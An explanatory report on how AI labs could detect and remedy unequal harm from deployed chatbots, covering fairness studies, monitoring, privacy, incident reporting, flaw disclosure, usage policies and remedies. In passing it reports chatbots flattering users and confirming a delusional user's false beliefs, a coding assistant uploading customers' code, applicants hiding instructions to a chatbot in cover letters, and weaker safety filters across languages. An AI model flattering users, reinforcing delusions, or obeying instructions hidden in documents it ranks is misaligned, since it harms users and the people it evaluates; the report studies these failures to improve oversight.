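"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots", an OpenAI study, used 1.1 million English prompts from paying users and sorted most of them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or a story. Six OpenAI models answered prompts as if the user had a name typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. One of the six, GPT-4o, also compared pairs of answers to find differences that fit a harmful stereotype. An example would be Mary and John both asking for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and Mary getting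 teaching projects while John gets engineering ones.

A chatbot's answers vary even when the name stays the same, so some pairs of answers will fit a stereotype by chance. If the chatbot chose teaching or engineering at random for everyone, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and another quarter would reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives zero when the choices are random. They also had to hide from GPT-4o which answer went with which name, because otherwise it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype.

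The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, and it exceeded 2 per cent when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories. For four models, stereotypes were three to 12 times as common in versions that had not been through the last stage of training. This supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that later training explains why newer models show less bias against Black applicants and women.

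The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.67 for stereotypes about Black users and 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users.

The study is strong evidence about how a chatbot responds to names, but a chatbot can also treat people differently because of how they write. The researchers kept each prompt's wording the same whichever name they attached to it, so their method could not detect the worse answers that Zhou and her colleagues found for less fluent prompts. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses differences in writing style.

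"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" examines fairness only to the person using the chatbot, not to people the chatbot ranks. Its reasons are that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's, and that OpenAI bans high-stakes automated decisions. Neither is a good reason for a lab not to examine how chatbots shortlist job applicants. People may ignore the ban, and even a rare use can affect many people, since a single conversation can affect 40 applicants.

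*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a less intrusive way to learn from conversations, using classifiers for psychological risks that score only the chatbot's replies. Developers would check the classifiers on invented conversations and outside datasets, so staff would not routinely have to read real conversations. But a classifier's estimated probabilities may be wrong in real use even if they are right on test data, and according to the study, a flag is not evidence that anyone was harmed. If an employer asked a chatbot to rank applicants' letters, bias in the ranking would also be hard to recognise from the reply alone, because the letters are in the employer's message.

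*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analysed ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people chose to share for payment. Researchers who work with volunteers could also ask them about their backgrounds and what happened after the chat, which a lab usually can't do. But few employers are likely to share conversations containing applicants' letters, and they might not have the right to.

### What practitioners told NIST

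*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, surveys the wider difficulties of monitoring. The researchers reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in spring 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and one for 157 participants in NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the material from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring. The last column of this table applies these categories to the employers' shortlist.

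| Category | Main question | What a lab might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether a new version ranks the same letters differently |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Whether the chatbot cuts off long batches of letters |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether employers trust the ranking without reading the letters |
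| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Whether applicants hide instructions to the chatbot in their letters |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether employers ignore a ban on hiring uses |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether dialect speakers lose interviews across thousands of employers |

Some barriers affect every category. Participants complained that there were no trusted guidelines on what to monitor or how, that monitoring was expensive, that qualified staff were scarce, and that companies kept useful information to themselves. Some said competition encouraged speed over oversight and that developers had too little incentive to worry about harm to people.

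Participants also asked how anyone could tell whether large-scale impacts were hurting certain groups more than others, and the field has no settled measures for this. Incident reporting systems don't solve the problem because they record particular events, and harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any single case. A company could do well in the other five categories and still know nothing about unequal hiring.

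The NIST study collects opinions and does not measure how common or serious each barrier is. Companies also have an interest in describing monitoring as difficult. Some barriers are real technical problems, but others, such as secrecy and low budgets, are at least partly the companies' own choices. NIST's *New Report*, a short summary of the study, says the agency is still considering how best to support people who do this monitoring.

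Secrecy matters because outsiders can't easily collect this information. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* complains that knowledge of AI's effects comes mainly from occasional investigative journalism. The non-profit coalition wants model developers to take the lead because they have a unique view of how people use their models. It praises Anthropic for publishing data on Claude's use in the economy, but calls such examples exceptions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge why: usage figures can help a company's competitors.

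### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would object to a company studying what they wrote. Job applicants whose letters an employer pastes into a chatbot have a stronger complaint, because they never agreed to the lab's terms.

Summaries of users' conversations can reveal private details even after names are removed. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests for such leaks in summaries of grouped conversations, gives the example of a summary that mentions an email address alongside the side effects of anxiety medication. Anyone who knows the address then knows something about its owner's mental health, and could use it for fraud or harassment. Fear of such leaks could also stop people from asking for help. The risks are greatest for vulnerable people, whom monitoring for unequal harm is supposed to protect.

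*CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone could extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Anthropic's test found no private details in descriptions of ordinary conversations, but this test does not show what a determined attacker could obtain. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and that a description can reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying any of its members.

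Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it uses the system to enforce its rules. In these cases it keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final check for identifying details, and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on Clio's groups alone. The company would struggle to catch spammers without identifying their accounts, but users should know that the strongest privacy protections do not cover this work.

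Looking for unfair treatment usually requires less intrusion than catching offenders. To investigate the employers' shortlist, the lab only needs to know that many employers rank applicants this way, not which florist ranked which applicants. It could learn this from the version of Clio with full privacy protections, then run its tests on invented letters.

The conflict is much sharper if the lab wants to measure the harm to real applicants. It would have to ask for their race or first language, or guess from their letters, and a database of such guesses would be unreliable and dangerous. Labs should probably leave that measurement to employers or regulators who can collect the information lawfully. *CanaryBench* recommends that companies publishing summaries use cautious settings, assess the privacy risks first, and set clear limits on who can see the data and how long they keep it.

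### Whether a lab is at fault for not looking

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that it can be wrong for a lab to avoid the privacy problem by not studying conversations at all. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has committed to act in another person's interests and has power over that person that they can't easily check. Lange thinks labs make a similar commitment when they design assistants that seem attentive and helpful and invite people to rely on them. The argument applies most clearly to companion chatbots, but it also covers general assistants that people use for months and trust with personal information.

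A fiduciary's duty of care includes a duty to investigate. Lange gives the example of a chatbot that spends several weeks confirming the false beliefs of a user prone to delusions. Each exchange may look harmless to the user, but the lab could see the pattern across many conversations. A lab that could detect such a harm as it builds up, but does not look, breaches its duty even if it could not have prevented the harm.

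The duty covers only reasonable inquiries. If a lab says that monitoring would cost too much, Lange would require it to show its systems and cost estimates to independent reviewers, who could publish their findings. Clio costs little to run, which suggests that few large labs could convincingly use this excuse to avoid a basic study of how people use their chatbots.

Lange answers the privacy objection similarly. Designing a system to protect privacy legitimately limits what a lab must find out, but a lab evades its duty if it chooses the design so that it can't learn about harm. The lab should therefore document its reasons for the design so that others can review them.

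This distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply, because companies often have mixed motives and can record only the respectable one. It may be more practical to ask whether the lab used available methods to study patterns without exposing individuals. If a lab has such methods and doesn't use them, its claim that privacy stopped it is weak. Lange does not settle how to weigh care against privacy in general, and warns that a duty to know also gives labs more power over their users.

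The argument has a more serious limit in the case of the employers' shortlist. Fiduciary duties are owed to particular people, and Lange is concerned with users. Here the user is the employer, and the applicants have no relationship with the lab and have not chosen to rely on it.

Job applicants might still benefit indirectly if a lab owes its regular users a duty of care. A biased ranking also hurts the employer, who may miss good candidates and break discrimination law without realising it, so the lab should look for hidden faults in the rankings it provides. But this protects applicants only while their interests match the employer's. If plenty of good applicants write standard English, the employer may lose almost nothing when the ranking is biased against those who don't. An employer who opens an account for one afternoon may not have the kind of relationship that creates the duty. And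 if the lab does breach its duty, it wrongs the employer, so the applicant has no complaint of her own.

Many applicants probably use the same chatbot to write their letters. The lab may then owe them care in how it helps them, but that duty does not obviously extend to how the chatbot ranks them in someone else's conversation. Lange allows labs to change their systems to protect outsiders, but the fiduciary argument does not require it.

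The lab's duty to applicants needs a different basis, one that does not depend on a relationship of trust. Thompson's view that people can be at fault for neglecting to find something out offers one. So do the UN Guiding Principles, which cover anyone whose rights a company affects and count its omissions as conduct. The AI Act's duty to monitor will also apply, but only to providers of high-risk systems. Lange's point about ignorance is still useful because it explains why a lab should not benefit from having chosen not to know.

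### Conversations the lab does not see

Anthropic's published results from Clio cover only people with free or individual paid accounts, but not business customers, including companies that build products on Claude. For safety investigations, Anthropic also studies some traffic from companies that connect their software directly to its models. It excludes certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep.

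A florist with an ordinary account might therefore appear in the published results, while a recruitment company that screens thousands of people a day would not. Labs have good reasons to promise businesses not to keep their data. A hospital, for example, may be unable to use a chatbot without such a promise. In return, the lab could require large customers to study their own traffic and report any patterns that suggest unequal treatment. Anthropic has published its method, so a capable software company could build something similar. Several thousand small employers could not, but the lab is more likely to be able to study their conversations already.

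When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the lab receives none of their conversations. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Public collections of chats are a poor substitute, because what people do with one chatbot is an unreliable guide to what they do with another. WildChat, for example, contains a million conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot. Anthropic's staff analysed it with Clio and found many requests to write prompts for an image generator, a task that was not among the main uses of Claude.

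If a lab also hosts its open-weight model, it can study how people use the hosted version and warn everyone who has downloaded the model about what it finds. But some people download a model because they don't want a company to see how they use it, so the lab may learn the least from the hosted version about the uses that most need attention.

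## Reports of harm from users, affected people and outside researchers

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the lab usually learns of a fault only if somebody reports it. Reports matter for hosted models too, because the lab's records end with the chatbot's answer. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes notes on doctors' appointments and tends to make mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule. The doctor was in the room and can spot the mistake, but the supplier sees only a plausible note.

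Many complaints reach labs through social media. In April 2025, users posted examples of a ChatGPT update that flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that this fault was likely to go viral because it seemed to affect everyone and the examples were often funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that appeared to involve ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond as quickly to those accounts, though it also could not fix the problem just by restoring an old version. A fault that affects only speakers of one dialect is even less likely to go viral.

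### What the incident databases contain

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The database relies on media reports, so it probably undercounts incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

The database's contents also depend on where its editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that Atherton found by searching the local press for cases that foreign media had missed. In the previous roundup, Atherton describes similar searches in the Balkans and asks for more reports from non-English sources.

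Nobody can tell from these records what share of the harm is unequal. Atherton sorts the 148 incidents by theme, with 27 about scams, 25 about political influence, eight about public power and civil rights, and five about jobs, prices and profiling. The last two groups make up about 9 per cent of the total, but that figure includes an allegation of price-fixing at petrol stations and excludes 12 cases of sexual imagery, many of whose victims were women or girls. Atherton also warns that a group's size does not measure how often that harm occurs. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort the same database by type of risk, which makes patterns easier to see but leaves the same gaps.

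The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 17,991 entries by 1 October 2026. Software compiles the entries from news articles, not from submitted reports, and AI writes the summaries and labels. The total includes hazards (events that might lead to harm), such as a forecast that AI will force 11 million Americans to change occupation. The labels name affected groups, but they are a poor guide to whether one group suffered more than another. For example, the monitor lists "women" as the affected group in one Bollywood actress's dispute with a company over the use of her image.

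In February 2025 the OECD also published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, so that governments and databases could record them in the same way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and counted 29 fields in the OECD's form, seven of them compulsory. The form covers more kinds of information than any of the other 11. But the framework is not legally binding (TRENDS Research, *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so it does not oblige anyone to file a report.

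### Turning complaints into evidence about a group

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database that covers a single system, such as one bank's loan decisions, rather than a catalogue of news events. People report their own bad experiences and say which groups they belong to. The administrator then compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all the people the system deals with.

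The administrator repeats the test after every report, so as to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeated testing gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm, and so does testing many groups at once. The method therefore demands stronger evidence than a single test would. In its simplest version, the administrator flags a group when its number of reports reaches

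*tβp* + *C*√(2.07 *t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)² / *α*))

Here *t* is the total number of reports, *p* is the group's share of the population, *k* is the number of groups tested, and *α* is the acceptable risk of ever raising a false alarm. The administrator chooses *β*, the excess that would cause concern. A value of 1 means any excess over the group's expected share, and 2 means twice that share. *C* reflects how much the count varies by chance and equals √(*βp*(1 − *βp*)).

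Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of a chatbot's users and files 35 of the first 100 reports. If its members reported at the same rate as everyone else, they would file about 20, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4. The actual count is 15 reports, or 3.75 standard deviations, above that. Chance alone would produce a count of 35 or more about once in 3,000 batches of 100 reports.

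If the administrator tests only this group, sets *β* at 1 and accepts a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 34.8, which the group just passes. In a single test with the same risk, 26 reports would have been enough. If the administrator tests ten groups, the threshold rises to 37.2, and the group would have to keep filing 35 per cent of reports until the total reached about 135. A stricter version, whose guarantee also holds for small numbers of reports, gives a threshold of 38.5 for one group.

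An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports, but this doesn't prove that the system harms the group more, because its members may be more likely to report harm. To account for this, Dai and colleagues assume a limit on the difference in reporting rates. In the example, the group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports. If its members are 25 per cent more likely than average to report a given harm, their real risk is about 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. That is only an estimate, because 100 reports are barely enough to establish that the group is over-represented at all.

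The opposite case is more troubling. Suppose the chatbot harms members of the group twice as often as other users, but members are half as likely to report the harm.

| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 1,600 |
| Users harmed | 80 (20%) | 160 (10%) |
| Harmed users who report | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Reports | 20 | 80 |

A group that makes up 20 per cent of a chatbot's users may be harmed more often than other users but report less of that harm, and so file only 20 per cent of the reports. The reports would then not show the extra harm. Collecting 10,000 reports instead of 100 would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. If the group reported even less often, the chatbot would appear to treat its members better than average. A lab therefore cannot treat a lack of disparity in the reports as evidence of fairness. It could learn more by asking a random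 sample of users, including those who had never complained, what had gone wrong.

### The trials on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of possible side effects. In early 2021, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The researchers replayed the reports of this condition in the order they arrived and checked whether any of 29 age and sex groups filed more than twice their expected share. One version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241.

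Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk, so the test picked the right groups, with less data than those studies used. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and a lab watching for unforeseen harms does not know that in advance.

No suitable reports existed for mortgages, so Dai and colleagues simulated them from the 2019 records of three large US lenders. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income, and they compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They also varied who complained. In the most helpful case, 90 per cent of rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, as did 10 per cent of those who were struggling. The least helpful case reversed those rates.

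With *β* at 1.2, the same version of the test flagged its first group after an average of about 640 complaints in the helpful case and 400 in the unhelpful one. In both cases, the flagged groups had actually suffered harmful refusals about 1.7 times as often as the average applicant. Raising *β* to 1.8, which required a larger excess, increased the number of complaints needed in the helpful case to about 16,400.

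These results are encouraging, with two reservations. Lenders consider more than debt and income, so some of the refusals the researchers counted as harmful may have been fair. More importantly, the simulated applicants complained according to their finances, so the trial did not test the method where it is most likely to fail, which is when applicants stay silent because they speak little English or fear the authorities.

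### How far the comparison with drug safety goes

Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the collected complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. The agencies that run VAERS look for side effects that people report unusually often and investigate them. A lab that answers every complaint but never counts them is taking the bureau's approach.

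Harm from the employers' shortlist is harder to detect through reports than harm from a vaccine. People know when they have had a vaccine, and a doctor can diagnose heart inflammation without comparing the patient with anyone else. A rejected applicant may not know that a chatbot was involved, and a rejection caused by dialect looks much like any other. Health authorities also know roughly how many people in each age group have had the vaccine. Nobody knows what share of the applicants wrote in a dialect, so there is no expected number of reports to compare with the actual number. A vaccine also changes much less often than a chatbot, which the lab may update several times before 100 reports arrive.

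Part of the gap comes from policy. Manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events to VAERS, whereas AI reporting is still largely voluntary, except where laws such as the AI Act require incident reports. The US government also runs VAERS, so vaccine makers do not control the evidence about their own products. A lab that runs its own reporting system can match complaints to particular updates and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body is independent of the lab, but it cannot fix the fault itself or easily match complaints to updates. For hiring, an equality regulator or an applicants' organisation could collect the reports, and the lab could tell it when the model had changed.

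### Flaws that outside researchers find

Researchers can send a chatbot thousands of matched letters, so they can discover problems that a single applicant can't. They then have to tell the right people. A 2025 paper by Longpre and others reviewed the law and policy on disclosing AI flaws and included a sample report form. Its broad definition of a flaw covers any behaviour that allows a system to violate a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and Longpre and colleagues' 2026 study builds on that definition. A penalty for dialect would count as a flaw even before anyone proved that an applicant had lost an interview because of it.

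In the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, the main forms at Anthropic and Google accepted only "vulnerabilities", a term from computer security. OpenAI had separate forms for vulnerabilities and unsafe content. It is unclear where a researcher should send evidence that a chatbot ranks some applicants unfairly. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know the labs' forms existed.

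Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that labs publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. This matters because models often have the same faults, as with the three models that marked down African-American English. Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required questions. People can use it to send one report to several labs, databases and agencies of their choice. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

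Testers also need legal protection. Someone who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may be breaking its terms of use, and the lab could close the account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a lab's promise not to do either if the person is testing in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential for security researchers. It should extend to tests for unfair treatment, since a researcher who submits hundreds of invented job applications could look like an employer breaking a ban on using the system for hiring.

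A lab's promise cannot protect testers from criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children can be illegal even when they are evidence of a fault, so anyone who checked whether Grok still produced them would take a serious legal risk. Few of the 12 systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves such material and, if it does, directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

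Companies can also pay people to look for unfairness. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping program seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. The company studied the problem and largely stopped automatic cropping in its phone apps. In 2021, it offered cash prizes for further evidence of bias in the program. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Bounties can therefore be used to find bias as well as security flaws, although this contest was a one-off and covered a single narrow program. Dai, Raji and colleagues add that bounties usually lead companies to fix one bug at a time, which does little to reveal a pattern across many users.

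Labs have put more effort into other kinds of flaw than into unequal treatment. After a dispute with the US government in June 2026 over whether users could get round the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic published a scale for rating such methods and opened a programme for disclosing them. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that treating risk as a property of the model pushes aside questions of rights, accountability and remedy. Anthropic had good reason to collect reports of ways round its safeguards. A similar programme for unequal treatment would cost it little, and many researchers already have results to submit.

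### Reports in other languages

People who use AI in languages other than English may face worse faults and find them harder to report. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), a Rest of World article, describes the worse faults. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the article's examples from Tigrinya, a language with about 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A patient who can read only the translation cannot tell that the software, not the doctor, made the mistake.

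One cause is that many developers in poorer countries use models with safety filters that someone else designed in English. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) notes that people there often write in languages with little training data, or mix two languages in one message, such as Hindi and English. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) reports that, of 61 model set-ups tested in ten languages, more than a third were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training data. Those tests measured whether models refused harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about the quality of ordinary answers, such as medical translations. A lab would have to test both refusals and ordinary answers in each language.

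User reports can show that a system harms some groups more than others. In 2020 and 2021, the non-profit Mozilla ran a study in which people used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

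There is less direct evidence about labs' own complaint channels. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts about FLARE-AI, mostly from North American and European organisations, and acknowledge that other regions need a say. Elizabeth Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a think tank, told Rest of World that big technology companies pay too little attention to language failures, discrimination and the inability of affected communities to seek a remedy. These problems could reduce the number of reports. For example, an applicant who lost an interview because of her hesitant English would probably have to complain in English.

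A lab could accept complaints in every language its chatbot can write, and use the chatbot to translate them for its staff. But a model that confuses antibiotics with insecticides may also mistranslate a complaint about that mistake. In languages where the model makes such errors, the lab needs people who can read the complaints. It could pay local clinics, universities or charities to collect and check reports. Software developers who adapt models for local use could also help, because they have probably met many of the faults already. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight AI projects in seven countries and 18 languages, and found that language and safety were among the main factors that shaped the projects.

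Someone at the lab must also have the authority to act on these reports. Werdmuller recalls that Facebook received at least 15 warnings about its role in Myanmar, where security forces killed thousands of Rohingya people in 2017, and that it had expanded there without hiring enough staff to meet local needs.

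## Company policies, remedies and engineers' views of their duties

A lab's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and the lab can close the accounts of customers who break it. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have rules about important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, but only Anthropic explicitly forbids discrimination.

### Four usage policies

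OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", including in employment, housing, credit and essential government services. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) referred only to "decisions", while the new rule also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or access to services. This matters for AI agents that could file or reject an application by themselves. OpenAI does not mention discrimination, but it bans classifying people by their personal traits and inferring sensitive attributes about them.

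Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans "discriminatory practices" based on protected attributes such as race, national origin and disability. It has been in force since 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Customers may use Claude to rank job candidates, but a qualified person must meaningfully review the ranking and be able to change it, and the customer must tell the candidates that AI was involved. The same conditions apply to rental applications, loans and government benefits. Anthropic had earlier limited its conditions to outputs that consumers see and exempted dealings between businesses, according to its *Usage policy update*. The current policy no longer contains that exemption, which a recruitment firm that sold rankings to employers might have relied on.

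Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights, for example in employment, housing, finance or social welfare. The earlier wording made no exception for supervised decisions. Yet Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language without introducing new policies or changing enforcement. Either Google had always allowed supervised decisions, or it relaxed the rule without announcing it.

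xAI now publishes its policies under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective since August, bans high-stakes automated decisions about people and makes no exception for human review. It also bans undressing real people in images, the use that made Grok notorious.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ban on discrimination | No | Yes | No | No |
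| Decisions on jobs, housing and credit | Need human review | Need review by a qualified person | Need human supervision if they harm rights | Banned if automated |
| Public benefits | Same rule | Same rule | Same rule | Not named |
| Telling the person affected | Not required | Required | Not required | General duty to be open about using AI |

These rules would protect the applicants in the employers' shortlist less than they appear to. Suppose the florist reads the chatbot's ranking and phones the top five applicants. OpenAI and Google might well accept that as human review, and SpaceXSI's ban might not apply, because a person made the final choice. But the florist never looks at the letters near the bottom, so the dialect penalty still affects who gets a call.

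Anthropic's rule is stricter, but it excludes internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. If the florist asked for a two-line summary of each letter and chose from those, the conditions might not apply, even if the summaries made dialect speakers sound less able. Anthropic also drops the requirement for human review when a decision is wholly favourable, such as granting a public benefit. This avoids pointless delay, but it could produce unequal treatment if the model approved most claims from one group immediately while more of another group's claims waited for human review.

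The details of human review would also have mattered in the humanities grants case. Fox handled ChatGPT's answers before the government acted on them, so the government could have claimed that a person had reviewed them. Fox had never administered grants, so it would have been hard to call Fox qualified under Anthropic's standard. It is debatable, though, whether research grants count as government assistance under that policy.

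### Who answers for a breach

The four companies put the responsibility mainly on their customers. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses make the customer fully liable for whatever its own users do. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for private users go further. Users accept sole responsibility for any impact of their use, including for "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place", and agree to cover the company's costs if their use leads to a claim against it.

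A florist with an ordinary account would therefore be responsible for testing the chatbot for dialect bias. These terms do not stop a rejected applicant from suing SpaceXSI, because she never accepted them, but the company could try to make the florist pay.

It is reasonable to hold users responsible for what they can see, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they may not know about a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when someone combines several components. The paper proposes keeping the user primarily responsible but giving suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By all four measures, the lab has a substantial share of the responsibility for the dialect penalty.

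A lab that allows a use on conditions may also lose a legal exemption. Under the EU's AI Act, a lab need not help a customer who turns its chatbot into a high-risk system if the lab has clearly told customers not to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow hiring uses with human review, so they would struggle to claim this exemption. SpaceXSI has a better argument for claiming it.

All four companies can restrict or close an account. Anthropic may first warn a customer or slow down the service. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, and under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI let customers appeal. None of the four policies offers an appeal to the people customers make decisions about, though Anthropic provides an email address for reporting biased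 outputs.

A lab can't tell from its records whether an employer read applicants' letters or told the applicants about the chatbot. Doing both would help applicants most, and a lab could at least remind employers of these conditions whenever someone pastes in a batch of letters.

According to its policy changelog, OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications and, until October 2022, to wait for approval. It dropped registration in November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, and relied on monitoring instead. That same year, OpenAI admitted that the misuse of GPT-3 had differed from what it had prepared for, which is a good argument for monitoring actual use. But by dropping registration, it also gave up a list of what its customers were building. OpenAI still requires prior approval for law-enforcement and national-security uses, so it could ask companies that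 sell hiring tools to register without reviewing every customer.

### From containing harm to repairing it

The table lists remedies a lab could use after confirming a harm, ordered from those that prevent further harm to those that help people already harmed.

| Remedy | Instance | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Microsoft, IBM and Megvii reduced errors on darker-skinned women's faces | Help anyone the old versions had misjudged |
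| Limit a feature | OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | Protect people without a well-known estate |
| Ban a user | Anthropic banned a network of spam accounts | Address unequal harm, since the case was about spam |
| Withdraw a product | OpenAI took down its AI-text detector | Stop schools from using other detectors |
| Warn deployers | OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings | Keep products built on it out of hospitals |
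| Correct past decisions | No known instance by a lab | |
| Compensate people | No known instance by a lab for an unequal use | |

In October 2025, after users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request. It said that representatives of other historical figures could also ask it to block their likenesses. The remedy was quick and did not require OpenAI to withdraw the whole product. But it depended on a complaint from people with influence, and OpenAI treated the problem as a matter of one person's image. Racist videos of an unknown person could do similar harm to a group without giving any estate a reason to complain.

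Warnings have also been too general. A hospital warned only that Whisper is unsuitable for high-risk settings does not know which patients' records need checking. A more useful warning would identify the affected versions and the kind of speaker or writer for whom they work poorly. No lab is known to have sent its customers such a warning about unequal treatment.

Correcting past decisions is harder because it usually requires the deployer's cooperation. In the grants case, a court ordered the government, not OpenAI, to withdraw the cancellations. The nearest recent example of a lab undoing its own harm is a privacy case. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), a researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding assistant was uploading customers' entire code repositories to the company, which said it would delete them. It could do this alone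 because it held the files. But deletion doesn't make an exposed password secret again, and some developers may have had to replace theirs.

A lab also cannot help correct a ranking after it has deleted the record. SpaceXSI normally deletes business customers' prompts and answers within 30 days, although it can keep some for purposes such as investigating abuse. Customers can also choose a service that deletes them within an hour, after which the company could not produce them even for a court. Deletion protects the applicants' privacy but also destroys evidence they might need months later. Employers could themselves keep the letters and rankings for as long as an applicant can bring a claim.

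Compensation is possible when someone can identify the victims. In 2023 an employer, the tutoring company iTutorGroup, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. One applicant had uncovered the practice by applying twice with different birth dates. The software applied a simple age limit, so the excluded applicants were fairly easy to identify. When a dialect penalty moves some people a few places down a list, there is no such clear group of victims.

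The OECD expects companies that contribute to a harm to help restore what people lost, where possible. If labs cannot work out which applicants lost interviews, they could pay into a fund that helps those affected have decisions rechecked or bring claims. A fund would be a poor substitute for individual compensation, but better than offering no remedy.

### Remedies that harm

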